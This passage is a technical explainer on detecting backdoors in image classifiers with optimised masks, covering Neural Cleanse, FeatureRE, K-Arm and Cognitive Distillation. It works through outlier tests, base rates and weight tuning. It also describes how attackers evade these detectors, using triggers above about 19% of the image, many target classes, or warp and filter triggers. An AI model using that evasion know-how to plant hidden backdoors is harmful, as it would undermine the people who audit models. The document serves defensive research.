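Fong and colleagues used a* to choose which mask to display, not to look for unusual images, and their default areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% are too coarse for detecting them. A 4×4 trigger on a 32×32 image covers 1.6%, so the lowest a* it could get is 5%, the same as an ordinary image that the model recognises from a small detail. A finer series of areas would separate the two, but each additional area requires another 1,600 steps.

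The series of masks also shows how evidence accumulates. For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image, and deleting the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. Fong and colleagues found that, among masks smaller than a*, a larger mask always scored at least as high as a smaller one for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. This was not guaranteed, because each mask must fill its fixed area, even if the extra pixels count against the class. But the figure is less striking than it sounds, because an image whose a* is 5% or 10% has fewer than two smaller masks to compare among the six default areas and passes automatically.

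### Do these masks describe the model?

Some gradient-based methods produce much the same saliency map even after random numbers replace the network's learned weights. Such a map cannot explain what the network has learned, even if it outlines the object in the photograph. Fong and colleagues tested their masks for this problem by randomising the weights of VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, progressively from the last layer back to the first. They used a version of the objective that combines preservation and deletion. The masks changed substantially, as they should, though the researchers judged this by eye from example images.

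They also ran the pointing game on the 4,952 photographs in the PASCAL VOC test set and about 50,000 from COCO. The extremal masks are nearly binary and have no single strongest point, so the researchers added up the masks for four small areas and blurred the sum. The table gives the percentage of hits on all images. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the effects, and Grad-CAM combines the activations of a late layer with their gradients.

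| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient map | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal masks | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

The extremal masks came first in one column out of four, and Grad-CAM, which needs far less compute, beat them in the other three. They were still much better than the gradient map in all four, whereas the 2017 masks had beaten it by only about one point on COCO. The two sets of results come from different networks, so they show a clear improvement but not its exact size.

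### Neural Cleanse: one patch for each class

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses mask size to test whether a trained model contains a backdoor. The defender has the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but not the poisoned training data. The method is a form of trigger inversion, which is designed to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the model alone.

Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small patch that moves every image into one class. If a backdoor makes the model classify any image with a small checkerboard on it as an "airplane", a patch no larger than the checkerboard is enough to do this. For a class without a backdoor, the patch has to override the content of every image, which should take many more pixels.

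For a candidate class t, it learns a mask m and a pattern Δ together. With 1 still meaning "keep the pixel" (the original paper uses the opposite convention), the altered image and the objective are

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ Δ

minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(t, f(x′)) + α‖1 − m‖₁, for clean images x

The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model assigns x′ to class t with high confidence. The last term penalises the size of the patch, and 1 − m is the patch's opacity at each pixel.

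This resembles the deletion objective of 2017, but the fill is a learned pattern Δ instead of blur or a fixed colour. All images also share the same mask and pattern, whereas an explanatory mask is optimised for a single image.

The procedure also adjusts the sparsity weight α during the search so that the patch makes the model assign more than 99% of the clean images to class t. The resulting size is therefore roughly the smallest that achieves that success rate, much as a* is the smallest area that reaches a set score. This makes the sizes for different classes comparable.

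### The outlier test

A model with ten classes yields ten patch sizes. To decide whether one is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues used the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median. Suppose the sizes are 100, 95, 105, 98, 102, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20.

1. The median of the ten norms is 99.5.
2. Their distances from 99.5 are 0.5, 4.5, 5.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 79.5. The median of these distances, the MAD, is 2.5.
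3. The anomaly index of a class is its distance divided by 1.4826 × MAD. For the last class this is 79.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 21.

The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The test usually flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median, since a backdoor should make a patch smaller. Here it flags the last class but not the class with norm 95, whose index is 1.2.

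The mean and standard deviation would give a much weaker signal, because the outlier pulls the mean down to 92 and raises the standard deviation to 24. This puts the outlier only about 3 standard deviations from the mean. The MAD would barely change if the last norm were 60 or 5 instead of 20.

### Results on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They poisoned four of these themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two, face recognisers called Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from an attack in which the trigger is designed to strongly activate chosen neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. In each backdoored model, the target class had the smallest patch.

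The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they were not always copies of the attacker's trigger. The table compares the L1 norms of the patches and the original triggers. The last column gives the overlap between the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer most important to the patch and the 1% most important to the original trigger, where 1 means the two sets are identical.

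| Model | Classes | Attacker's trigger | Reconstructed patch | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

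In the last two models, the search found a much smaller patch in a different part of the image, and it relied on mostly different neurons. A small norm therefore shows that some small pattern controls the model, but not what the attacker's pattern looks like. The difference between the two patterns mattered when Wang and colleagues tried to disable the backdoor in Trojan Square. They removed 30% of the neurons that the reconstructed patch activated, which cut the patch's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model on correctly labelled images that carried the reconstructed patch worked better, reducing the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

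The test also flagged some classes that were not backdoor targets, one in Trojan Square and 23 in the YouTube Face model. If patch sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2% of classes would fall below the cut-off by chance, or roughly 29 out of 1,283. But no class in the clean version of the same model fell below it, so chance is not an obvious explanation. Wang and colleagues argued that the flagged classes were easier to attack and that a warning about them was useful. This argument is reasonable for someone repairing a model, but the warning is less helpful to someone trying to find out whether the model was attacked.

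Small patches can exist without any attacker. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues found a pattern of 822 pixels, 1.6% of the image, that made a normally trained ImageNet classifier label 70% of unseen photographs of loggerhead turtles as "kangaroo". The pattern only had to work on one class of image, which makes it easier to find than one that works on all classes. One remedy, Ex-Ray, compares the neurons that a patch affects with those that normally distinguish the two classes, and treats the patch as natural if the two sets largely overlap.

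### Cost, large triggers and multiple triggers

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class. For the YouTube Face model, each class took 14.6 seconds on one graphics card, for a total of 5.2 hours. A full scan of one of the Trojan models could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues shortened the scan by stopping the searches early, then finishing them only for the 100 classes with the smallest patches and for 100 random classes that provided a baseline. This cut the YouTube Face scan to 1.3 hours and still found the target class.

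A later method, K-Arm, repeatedly picks the class that looks most promising, based on how small its patch is and how fast it is shrinking. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), K-Arm shortened scans by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early method. In one of the report's examples, the true target class still had a larger patch than many non-target classes after several rounds, so stopping too early could discard it.

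The attacker can also defeat the size comparison with a larger trigger. On the traffic-sign model, detection failed once the white square exceeded 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, because reaching the target class then took about as large a patch as reaching the others. The limit depends on how large a patch the other classes require, and was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. A square that large is easy to see, which may deter an attacker who needs to hide it from people.

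Backdooring many classes at once also undermines the test, because the target classes are no longer outliers. On the traffic-sign model, the outlier test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still reconstructed every trigger correctly, so someone inspecting the patches could see the problem. Using several triggers for one class does not hide the backdoor but makes it harder to remove. With nine white squares in different positions as triggers, a single run found only one of them. Three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

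### Triggers that change the style of an image

A mask and a pattern can describe only a trigger that puts the same pixels into every image. A warp moves the pixels of each photograph, and a colour filter changes them according to their original values, so neither can be described this way. Wang, Mei and colleagues (*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, 2022) tested four other inversion methods that assume a fixed trigger of this kind. For each attack, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean models on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of models that each method classified correctly; guessing would score 50%. The last column shows their own method, FeatureRE.

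| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95 | 95 | 93 | 100 | 98 |
| Colour filter | 83 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 93 |
| Warp | 78 | 73 | 50 | 73 | 93 |
| Different for each image | 58 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 95 |

K-Arm detected all 20 models with a patch trigger and none of the 20 with a filter trigger. FeatureRE applies the mask to deep features instead of pixels. It relies on the observation that triggered images produce similar values in a small set of neurons, regardless of what else the images contain. It learns an image transformation and a feature mask together, and limits the mask to 5% of the features. When an attacker trained models specifically to break this regularity, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%, but the models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%.

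Tao and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the search instead. Because the objective multiplies the mask by the pattern, the two are hard to optimise together, and the search often ends at a poor solution with many faint pixels. In one test, Neural Cleanse searched for a patch that would make a normally trained CIFAR-10 model classify images of planes as "dog". Its patch changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, many at less than 10% opacity, and worked on 66% of images. Tao and colleagues dropped the mask and penalised changes to individual pixels, using a function that favours either no change or a large one. Their pattern changed 39 pixels and worked on 83% of images.

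The better search also detected some warping backdoors. On four publicly available models with such backdoors, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, all below the cut-off, while the new method gave 2.25 to 3.15. Tao and colleagues concluded that these models had learned low-level features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. A trigger that covers the whole image can therefore leave a small shortcut in the model, but this isn't guaranteed.

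A later comparison suggests that better optimisation solves only part of the problem. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, adapted to a new task by a small added network. They trained 10 clean versions and 40 backdoored ones, whose triggers included warps and nearly invisible changes to the whole image. Neural Cleanse separated backdoored from clean models with an AUROC of 49.5%, about the same as guessing. It identified 4 of the 40 target classes and wrongly flagged 140 others. Tao and colleagues' method reached 68.7%, but found the target class in only two of the ten models with a warping trigger.

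Jindal and colleagues reached 97.3% by limiting how much each pixel can change rather than how many can change. With that limit fixed, size no longer distinguishes the classes, so their score combines how often the reconstructed trigger works with how easily the search found it.

### Trigger inversion after Neural Cleanse

Most later methods have kept the basic structure of Neural Cleanse, a classification loss plus a penalty on the trigger. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), Sun and Kolter observed that these methods differ mainly in the penalty and in how they insert the trigger into the image. They also noted that the two terms are hard to balance without expertise or a careful search. Fong and colleagues made a similar complaint about explanatory masks. Sun and Kolter's own method reconstructs a trigger from one image without a mask, using a fixed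 limit on the total change instead of a size penalty. It identifies the target class by checking whether the reconstructed trigger also works on other images.

For text, the mask selects words instead of pixels. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes methods that represent each trigger word by a mask over the entire vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen word and 0 for all others. The search allows values between 0 and 1 and is meant to push them towards one or the other. Every word's mask has a norm of 1, so the mask's size carries no information.

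The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019, tested many of these methods in competitive rounds. Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion to be "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew larger. They considered the traditional methods computationally infeasible for large language models, because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

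### A poisoned class without its poisoned samples

Even when Neural Cleanse works perfectly, it identifies only a target class and a patch. All images share that patch, so there is a norm for each class but not for each image. Someone who has trained a model on 50,000 photographs can learn that "airplane" is the target class, but not which pictures labelled "airplane" show horses with a checkerboard in the corner.

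Wang and colleagues offered a filter as a partial solution for images arriving at a deployed model. It measured how strongly each image activated the neurons that the reconstructed patch activated most, and flagged images above a threshold. When the filter wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 2% of triggered images for the four models with white squares. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% for the two Trojan models, whose reconstructed patches had little in common with the real triggers. Because it needs a reconstructed patch, the filter also misses any trigger that the inversion misses. It scores each image by neuron activations, not by mask size.

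## Cognitive Distillation: a mask for every sample (2023)

Cognitive Distillation optimises a separate mask for each image and uses the mask's size as that image's score. Huang and colleagues designed it for a defender who trains a classifier on data from an untrusted source. The attacker can alter the data but not the training process. The defender does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target class or which samples are clean.

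The defender first trains a model on the suspect data without filtering it, so the model learns any backdoor the data contains. They then use that model to compute a mask for every training image and remove the images with suspiciously small masks. The same procedure can screen images that users send to a deployed model.

### The objective

For an image x and a trained model f, the search solves

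minimise over m: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m)

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

The fill δ is a random colour, with one value between 0 and 1 for each colour channel. All removed pixels get the same colour, and the search draws a new one at every step.

The first term adds up the absolute changes in the model's outputs. Suppose the whole image has logits of 5 for airplane, 2 for horse and 1 for bird. A masked image with logits of 8, 0 and 1 raises the probability of "airplane" from 93.6% to 99.9%, so it would score better than an exact copy of the original output under the 2017 preservation objective. In Cognitive Distillation, it receives a penalty of 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, because the mask has to reproduce the original output, including the scores of the losing classes.

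### One run, step by step

The procedure for one image is short enough to write out in full:

```
target = f(x)                        computed once
w = 1 for every pixel                the numbers being optimised
repeat 100 times:
    m    = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2         always between 0 and 1
    δ    = a new random colour
    x'   = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ
    loss = ‖target − f(x')‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m)
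    update w with Adam, learning rate 0.1
score = sum of (tanh(w) + 1) / 2     the mask norm
```

The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The scaled tanh keeps the mask values between 0 and 1 however the optimiser changes w. The starting value of 1 is illustrative and gives m = 0.88, so the search begins with most of the image visible. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, like the random colours, so if the model takes images with the average colour subtracted, the subtraction should come after the masking.

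Huang and colleagues set both of Adam's decay rates, which control how much weight the optimiser gives to earlier gradients, to 0.1 instead of the usual 0.9 and 0.999. Each update therefore depends almost entirely on the latest gradient. Because the two rates are equal, no value of w can move by more than the learning rate in one step. A pixel that starts at w = 1 therefore needs at least 30 steps to reach w = −2, where m is 0.018 and the pixel has almost disappeared.

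Scanning the full CIFAR-10 training set takes more forward and backward passes than training the classifier did. Masks for the 50,000 images require 5 million passes, as many as 100 epochs of training (an epoch uses each training image once), and Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers for only 60 epochs.

The final mask is a compromise between the three terms. Ignoring the smoothness term, removing a pixel lowers the loss whenever it changes the output by less than α. The procedure does not check whether the model still assigns the masked image to the original class, so a small norm alone does not guarantee that the remaining pixels are enough to produce that class. An implementer can check this by running the masked image through the model with several fill colours.

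### Sums or averages

An implementer also needs to know whether each term is a sum or an average over its elements, because this changes what the weights mean. The README of the released code, *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"* (Huang, Ma, Erfani and Bailey, 2023), describes the mask penalty as an L_p norm with p = 1, which is a sum. It does not specify how the code scales the output term or the total variation. It calls the sparsity weight "gamma", which the paper uses for the strictness of the detection threshold.

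The published settings suggest that the total variation is an average. For CIFAR-10 with logits, the sparsity weight is α = 0.01 and the total variation weight is β = 10. A mask that keeps the whole 32×32 image leaves the output unchanged and has zero total variation, so its only penalty is 0.01 × 1,024 = 10.24 for sparsity. A mask that keeps just a 4×4 trigger away from the edge has 16 places where a 1 borders a 0. If the total variation were a sum, these would add a penalty of 160, and keeping the whole image would give a lower loss, but the masks in the paper do pick out small triggers. Averaged over the 1,024 pixels, the total variation penalty is 0.16, the same as the sparsity penalty for the trigger's 16 pixels.

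Summing the output term over the ten logits, instead of averaging, makes it ten times larger. Choosing the wrong one therefore has the same effect as setting the sparsity and smoothness weights ten times too large or too small.

Other implementations compute the mask penalty differently. For example, pytorch-mighty's *Source code for mighty.trainer.mask*, which learns a deletion mask with a blurred fill, averages the penalty over the pixels. So a value of α that works in one program can be badly wrong in another.

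### Why the search needs no label

The search tries to match the model's own output f(x), so it never uses the image's label. A defender can therefore run it on a poisoned training set without relying on labels the attacker may have changed, and on images sent to a deployed model, which have no labels.

In the horse example, the training label and the model's prediction are both "airplane", and the search looks for whatever produces that prediction. If the model had failed to learn the backdoor and still predicted "horse", the mask would have to preserve the evidence for "horse" instead. The trigger would then be an ordinary part of the picture, and there would be no reason to expect a small mask. The same image can therefore get very different scores depending on how the model responds to it.

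Working without labels also means that the computation per image barely grows with the number of classes, since only the model's output gets slightly larger, whereas Neural Cleanse needs one search per class.

### Matching logits or features

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of the method. CD-L matches the logits, and CD-F matches the deep features from the last activation layer.

CD-F is stricter than CD-L. In the horse example, some deep features may respond to the animal's legs even though the checkerboard determines the prediction. If the linear classifier gives those features little weight, CD-L can remove the legs with almost no change to the logits. CD-F must also preserve the features themselves, so its mask is more likely to keep part of the horse. CD-L is therefore better suited to isolating what drives a prediction, and it also detected backdoored samples better on average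 in the 2023 tests.

CD-F needs only a feature extractor, so it can in principle work on a model that has no classes. The norms from the two versions are not comparable, because the versions measure the change in output on different scales and Huang and colleagues used a sparsity weight ten times smaller for CD-F.

### Why the fill is a random colour

With any fixed fill, the mask leaves out pixels that already match the fill. This is why the masks omitted the dark squares of a trigger when Huang and colleagues tried a black fill.

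This is a problem for detection as well as explanation. With a black fill, a photograph taken at night would tend to get a small mask just because it is dark, so a detector that looks for small masks could mistake it for a backdoored image.

A fixed grey fill would just have the same problem with grey pixels. The table shows how much removing a pixel changes its value under each fill, using the average change for the random fill.

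| Fill | Black pixel (0) | Grey pixel (0.5) | White pixel (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random colour | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With random colours, no pixel matches the fill at every step, so removing any pixel has a visible effect on average. This effect is equally large for black and white pixels, but still only half as large for mid-grey ones. The masks in Huang and colleagues' examples included the dark squares of the trigger, and could also include dark parts of a horse and a peacock in clean photographs.

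Redrawing the colour also makes it harder for the search to rely on one background, since an artefact that works only against a grey surround stops working when the surround turns red. But it makes the loss random, so two runs on the same image can end with slightly different norms.

### Comparison with the 2017 mask and Neural Cleanse

All three methods optimise a mask by gradient descent while the model stays fixed. The table uses 1 for a kept pixel throughout.

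| | Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask | Neural Cleanse | Cognitive Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search for each | image and chosen class | class | image |
| What the search learns | mask | mask and pattern Δ | mask |
| Output term | probability of the chosen class | cross-entropy with the target class | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ |
| Size term | α‖1 − m‖₁ | α‖1 − m‖₁ | α‖m‖₁ |
| Smoothness term | yes | no | yes |
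| Fill | blur by default | the learned pattern Δ | a new random colour at each step |
| A small region means | deleting little destroys the class | a small patch moves any image into the class | a small part reproduces the output |

Cognitive Distillation differs from the two older methods mainly in its output term. The older methods lower or raise the score of one class, while Cognitive Distillation tries to keep the whole output unchanged. Its size penalty also applies to what the mask keeps, rather than to what the mask removes or replaces.

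Neural Cleanse can also generate new pixel values. Sun and Kolter require a reconstructed trigger to have a high attack success rate and to look like the attacker's trigger. The Neural Cleanse patches for the two Trojan models met only the first requirement. Cognitive Distillation avoids this problem because it can only keep pixels that are already in the image. However, it needs an image that contains the trigger, whereas Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger using only clean images.

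Huang and colleagues make a similar comparison in their paper's appendix, but misstate the 2017 objective. Their version minimises the cross-entropy with the chosen class and penalises deletion. If the model already recognises the class, this would tend to delete little, because the untouched image has a low cross-entropy and no penalty. Fong and Vedaldi's deletion objective instead minimises the class probability, which raises the cross-entropy. The appendix also omits their smoothness term. The code in pytorch-mighty has the expected form, adding the class probability to penalties for deletion and roughness.

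### From a norm to a decision

The detection rule flags an image as backdoored if its mask norm is at or below a threshold t:

flag x if ‖m‖₁ ≤ t

To screen images at test time, Huang and colleagues assume that the defender has a small set of samples known to be clean. The defender computes their masks with the same model and settings, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the norms, and sets

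t = μ − kσ

A larger k (γ in the paper) lowers the threshold, so the rule flags fewer images. If the clean norms have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 60, k = 1 gives a threshold of 240 and k = 3 gives 120. When the norms vary a lot, a large k can make the threshold negative, and the rule then flags nothing.

A defender cleaning a training set may have no trusted samples. Huang and colleagues suggest looking for norms far below the mean or median of the whole set, but the backdoored samples distort this baseline. Suppose 5% of the samples are backdoored, with norms averaging 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and the rest are clean as above. The overall mean falls to 288 and the standard deviation rises to about 79. With k = 3, the threshold drops from 120 to about 52, which would catch only a third of the backdoored samples if their norms are normally distributed. The median falls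 only from 300 to about 296, so a threshold based on the median and the MAD, as in Neural Cleanse, would be distorted less.

### The base-rate problem

Even with a reliable set of clean samples, most of the flagged images can be clean, because clean images far outnumber backdoored ones. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 samples are backdoored and that the clean norms follow a normal distribution. With k = 1, about 15.9% of clean samples fall below the threshold. If the detector catches 475 of the backdoored samples, it also flags about 1,507 clean ones, so only 24% of the flagged images are backdoored.

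The next table shows the effect of a stricter threshold. The last column assumes that the detector still catches 475 backdoored samples, which is possible only if their mask norms are far below those of the clean samples.

| k | Clean samples below t | Clean samples flagged, out of 9,500 | Backdoored share of flagged samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 1,507 | 24% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 216 | 69% |
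| 3 | 0.13% | 13 | 97% |

If only 100 of the 10,000 samples were backdoored and the detector caught 95 of them at k = 1, the share would fall to about 6%. The AUROC would not reflect this drop, since it does not depend on how common backdoored samples are.

How much these false alarms matter depends on the use. Someone cleaning a training set can often tolerate losing 16% of the clean images, and in the first example only 25 backdoored samples would remain among about 8,000. A deployed model that rejected 16% of ordinary requests would be much harder to accept.

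Huang and colleagues report these hit rates and false alarm rates for CD-L against the patch trigger on CIFAR-10's test images, with k = 1 and the threshold based on 1% of the clean training set. The last column is calculated from the two rates for a set in which 5% of images are backdoored.

| Network | Backdoored images caught | Clean images flagged | Backdoored share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
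| VGG-16 | 100% | 11.0% | 32% |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 14.5% | 27% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.8% | 15.5% | 25% |
| PreActivationResNet-101 | 44.0% | 14.7% | 14% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.6% | 15.5% | 24% |

The false alarm rates are close to the 15.9% that a normal distribution predicts. For this attack and six others, each tested on the same five networks, the rate was between 11.0% and 16.8%. This supports the normal approximation at k = 1 but not at k = 3, where the rate depends on the few clean images with the smallest masks. The detector reached the assumed hit rate of 95% for only 16 of these 35 models.

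The approximation failed for an eighth attack, which uses optimised noise and leaves the labels unchanged. CD-L flagged between 33% and 37% of clean images for this attack. Two of the competing detectors also had unusually many false alarms, so the test set may be the cause rather than the masks.

A defender can also use the ranking directly instead of setting a threshold. Huang and colleagues did this when combining their scores with Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method that removes a backdoor by increasing the model's loss on suspected samples and reducing it on trusted ones. They treated the 2.5% of samples with the smallest norms as backdoored and the 70% with the largest as clean, and assigned the uncertain samples in between to neither group. With 5% poisoning, a perfect ranking would fill the first group entirely with backdoored samples. But the rule always selects 2.5%, so in a clean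 training set of 50,000 images it would still select 1,250 for the model to unlearn.

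## Choosing the sparsity and smoothness weights

Cognitive Distillation can rank clean images as more suspicious than backdoored ones if the sparsity weight α is wrong. A linear model simple enough to solve by hand shows how this happens.

### What α does in a linear model

Take an invented model with a single output, the sum of one contribution from each pixel. Pixel i contributes c_i = w_i x_i, its weight times its brightness, which is also its gradient times input. With a fill of zero and no smoothness term, the search minimises

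|Σ c_i(1 − m_i)| + α Σ m_i

If no contribution is negative, the absolute value has no effect and the expression rearranges to

Σ c_i + Σ (α − c_i) m_i

Each pixel now has its own term. Raising m_i from 0 to 1 changes the total by α − c_i, so the best mask keeps exactly the pixels whose contribution c_i exceeds α. This mask is the same thresholded gradient-times-input map as for the 2017 deletion mask, and its norm is the number of pixels it keeps.

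Suppose two images each reach a score of 10. In the backdoored image, the trigger's four pixels contribute 2.5 each. In the clean image, 100 pixels contribute 0.1 each.

| α | Norm of backdoored image | Norm of clean image | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 100 | correct |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | reversed |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | tied |

At α = 0.2, keeping the 100 pixels of the clean image would add 20 to the objective, while losing its whole score adds only 10, so the search returns an empty mask. The trigger's pixels stay in the mask until α reaches 2.5. For any α between 0.1 and 2.5, the clean image therefore has the smaller mask norm, and a detector that flags small norms would flag it. Real networks also produce reversed rankings, although not necessarily for this reason.

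If α is too small, the mask keeps background pixels as well. Suppose the images are 32×32 and each remaining pixel contributes 0.001. At α = 0.0005, both masks keep all 1,024 pixels, so their norms can't distinguish the two images. In this example α has to lie between 0.001, the contribution of a background pixel, and 0.1, the contribution of a pixel on the clean object, but a defender with a real network doesn't know either value.

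### Contributions that cancel

Pixels can also lower a class's score. If one pixel contributes +1 and another −1, removing both leaves the output unchanged and reduces the sparsity penalty by 2α, however small α is. The mask can therefore omit a pixel that has a large effect on the score.

Cancellation can also make the mask of a clean image very small. If the clean image above also had ten pixels that each add 3 to the score and ten that each subtract 3, its score would still be 10, but the search could match it by keeping only three of the +3 pixels and a third of another. The norm would fall from 100 to 3.33, below the backdoored image's 4, even at α = 0.05. The 2017 objectives do not have this problem in a linear model because they push a score up or down instead of matching it, so each pixel still counts separately.

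Cognitive Distillation makes cancellation harder by matching all the logits, so the effects of removing pixels have to cancel in every logit. Its fill is also random, so the effects have to cancel for different fill values. With a grey fill of brightness δ, removing pixel i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − δ). Two removed pixels therefore cancel for every δ only if they have equal and opposite weights and the same brightness.

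### What β does

The smoothness weight β makes whether a pixel is worth keeping depend on its neighbours. If the total variation is averaged over the pixels, as the published settings suggest, each border between a 1 and a 0 in the mask of a 32×32 image adds β/1,024 to the loss. A pixel kept on its own has four such borders, so it has to contribute more than α + 4β/1,024 to be worth keeping. Removing a useless pixel from the middle of a kept region lowers the loss by α but adds 4β/1,024, because it creates four new borders. The table shows both effects at α = 0.01.

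| β | Contribution needed to keep an isolated pixel | Useless pixel inside a kept region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | removed |
| 10 | 0.049 | kept |
| 100 | 0.40 | kept |

A larger β fills holes and deletes specks, so the norm no longer counts only the pixels that the model needs. This may do little harm to detection, because filling holes mostly enlarges the masks of solid objects and deleting specks shrinks the masks of scattered triggers. Both changes can widen the gap in mask size between clean and backdoored images.

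### Image size and output scale

If the sparsity penalty sums over pixels, the penalty for a mask that keeps every pixel is 49 times as large for a 224×224 image as for a 32×32 one at the same α. Huang and colleagues used a smaller α for the larger images, and β = 10 in all the settings below.

| Data | Version | α | Penalty for keeping the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (traffic signs), 32×32 | CD-L | 0.01 | 10.24 |
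| CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 32×32 | CD-F | 0.001 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet subset, 224×224 | CD-L | 0.001 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet subset, 224×224 | CD-F | 0.0001 | 5.02 |

α is ten times smaller for ImageNet, but the images have 49 times as many pixels, so the penalty for keeping a given fraction of the image is still about five times as large as on CIFAR-10. The output term may also be larger, because the ImageNet subset has 200 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. If the code sums over the logits and each logit changes by a similar amount, the output term is 20 times larger, and the penalty is weaker relative to it than on CIFAR-10. If the code averages over the logits instead, the relative penalty is about five times stronger on ImageNet.

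The usage example in the code released by Huang and colleagues sets α to 0.01 and β to 10. Copying these values for 224×224 photographs makes the sparsity weight ten times the published one, and a full mask then adds about 502 to the loss.

Doubling the model's outputs has the same effect as halving the weights. In the linear example, α = 0.15 gives the clean image an empty mask and reverses the ranking. With the same α and outputs twice as large, each of the clean image's 100 pixels would contribute 0.2 and the mask would keep them all.

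In a study of face photographs, Huang and colleagues used CD-L with α = 0.001 and β = 1,000. They also raised the number of search steps from 100 to 300 and lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.075. The classifier predicted 40 attributes, such as hair colour, and the masks marked recognisable parts of the face. β was 100 times its usual value, which would favour smooth masks like these.

### How sensitive detection is to the weights

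Huang and colleagues tested five values of α (0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) on training sets with 5% poisoning. Detection was stable from 0.005 to 0.05 for every attack, so a defender does not need the exact value. But this tenfold range is narrower than the range of values Huang and colleagues used across datasets and versions, so a defender working with a new kind of data could easily start outside it.

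The AUROC hardly changed across β values of 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100. Small values gave sparse masks and large values gave smooth ones that were easier to interpret, so the choice of β matters mainly to someone who wants to look at the masks.

Both tests varied one weight at a time, so they do not show whether a different β would shift the useful range of α. A stable AUROC means only that the ranking of samples is preserved, so a detection threshold computed at one α does not carry over to another.

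The results are also averages over several networks, whose outputs may have different scales. At the standard α of 0.01, CD-L's AUROC against the patch trigger on CIFAR-10 was 100% for ResNet-18 but 74.10% for PreActivationResNet-101. We cannot tell from the averages whether a different α would have improved detection for PreActivationResNet-101.

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) suggests that average scores can be misleading when choosing the sparsity and smoothness weights. Bansal and colleagues studied how saliency maps respond to settings that users choose by habit or trial and error. One of their methods was Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask, which they ran on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, varying the blur radius, the number of optimisation steps and the random seed, but not the sparsity or smoothness weight. Individual masks for an ordinary ResNet-50 changed considerably with all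 three settings, but scores averaged over the dataset did not reveal this.

The number of steps mattered most. Changing it made the average insertion score vary 74 times as much as changing the seed did, compared with 16.6 times for the blur radius. Cognitive Distillation also stops after a fixed number of steps, so its mask norms may depend on that number as well as on the two weights.

### Tuning α by eye

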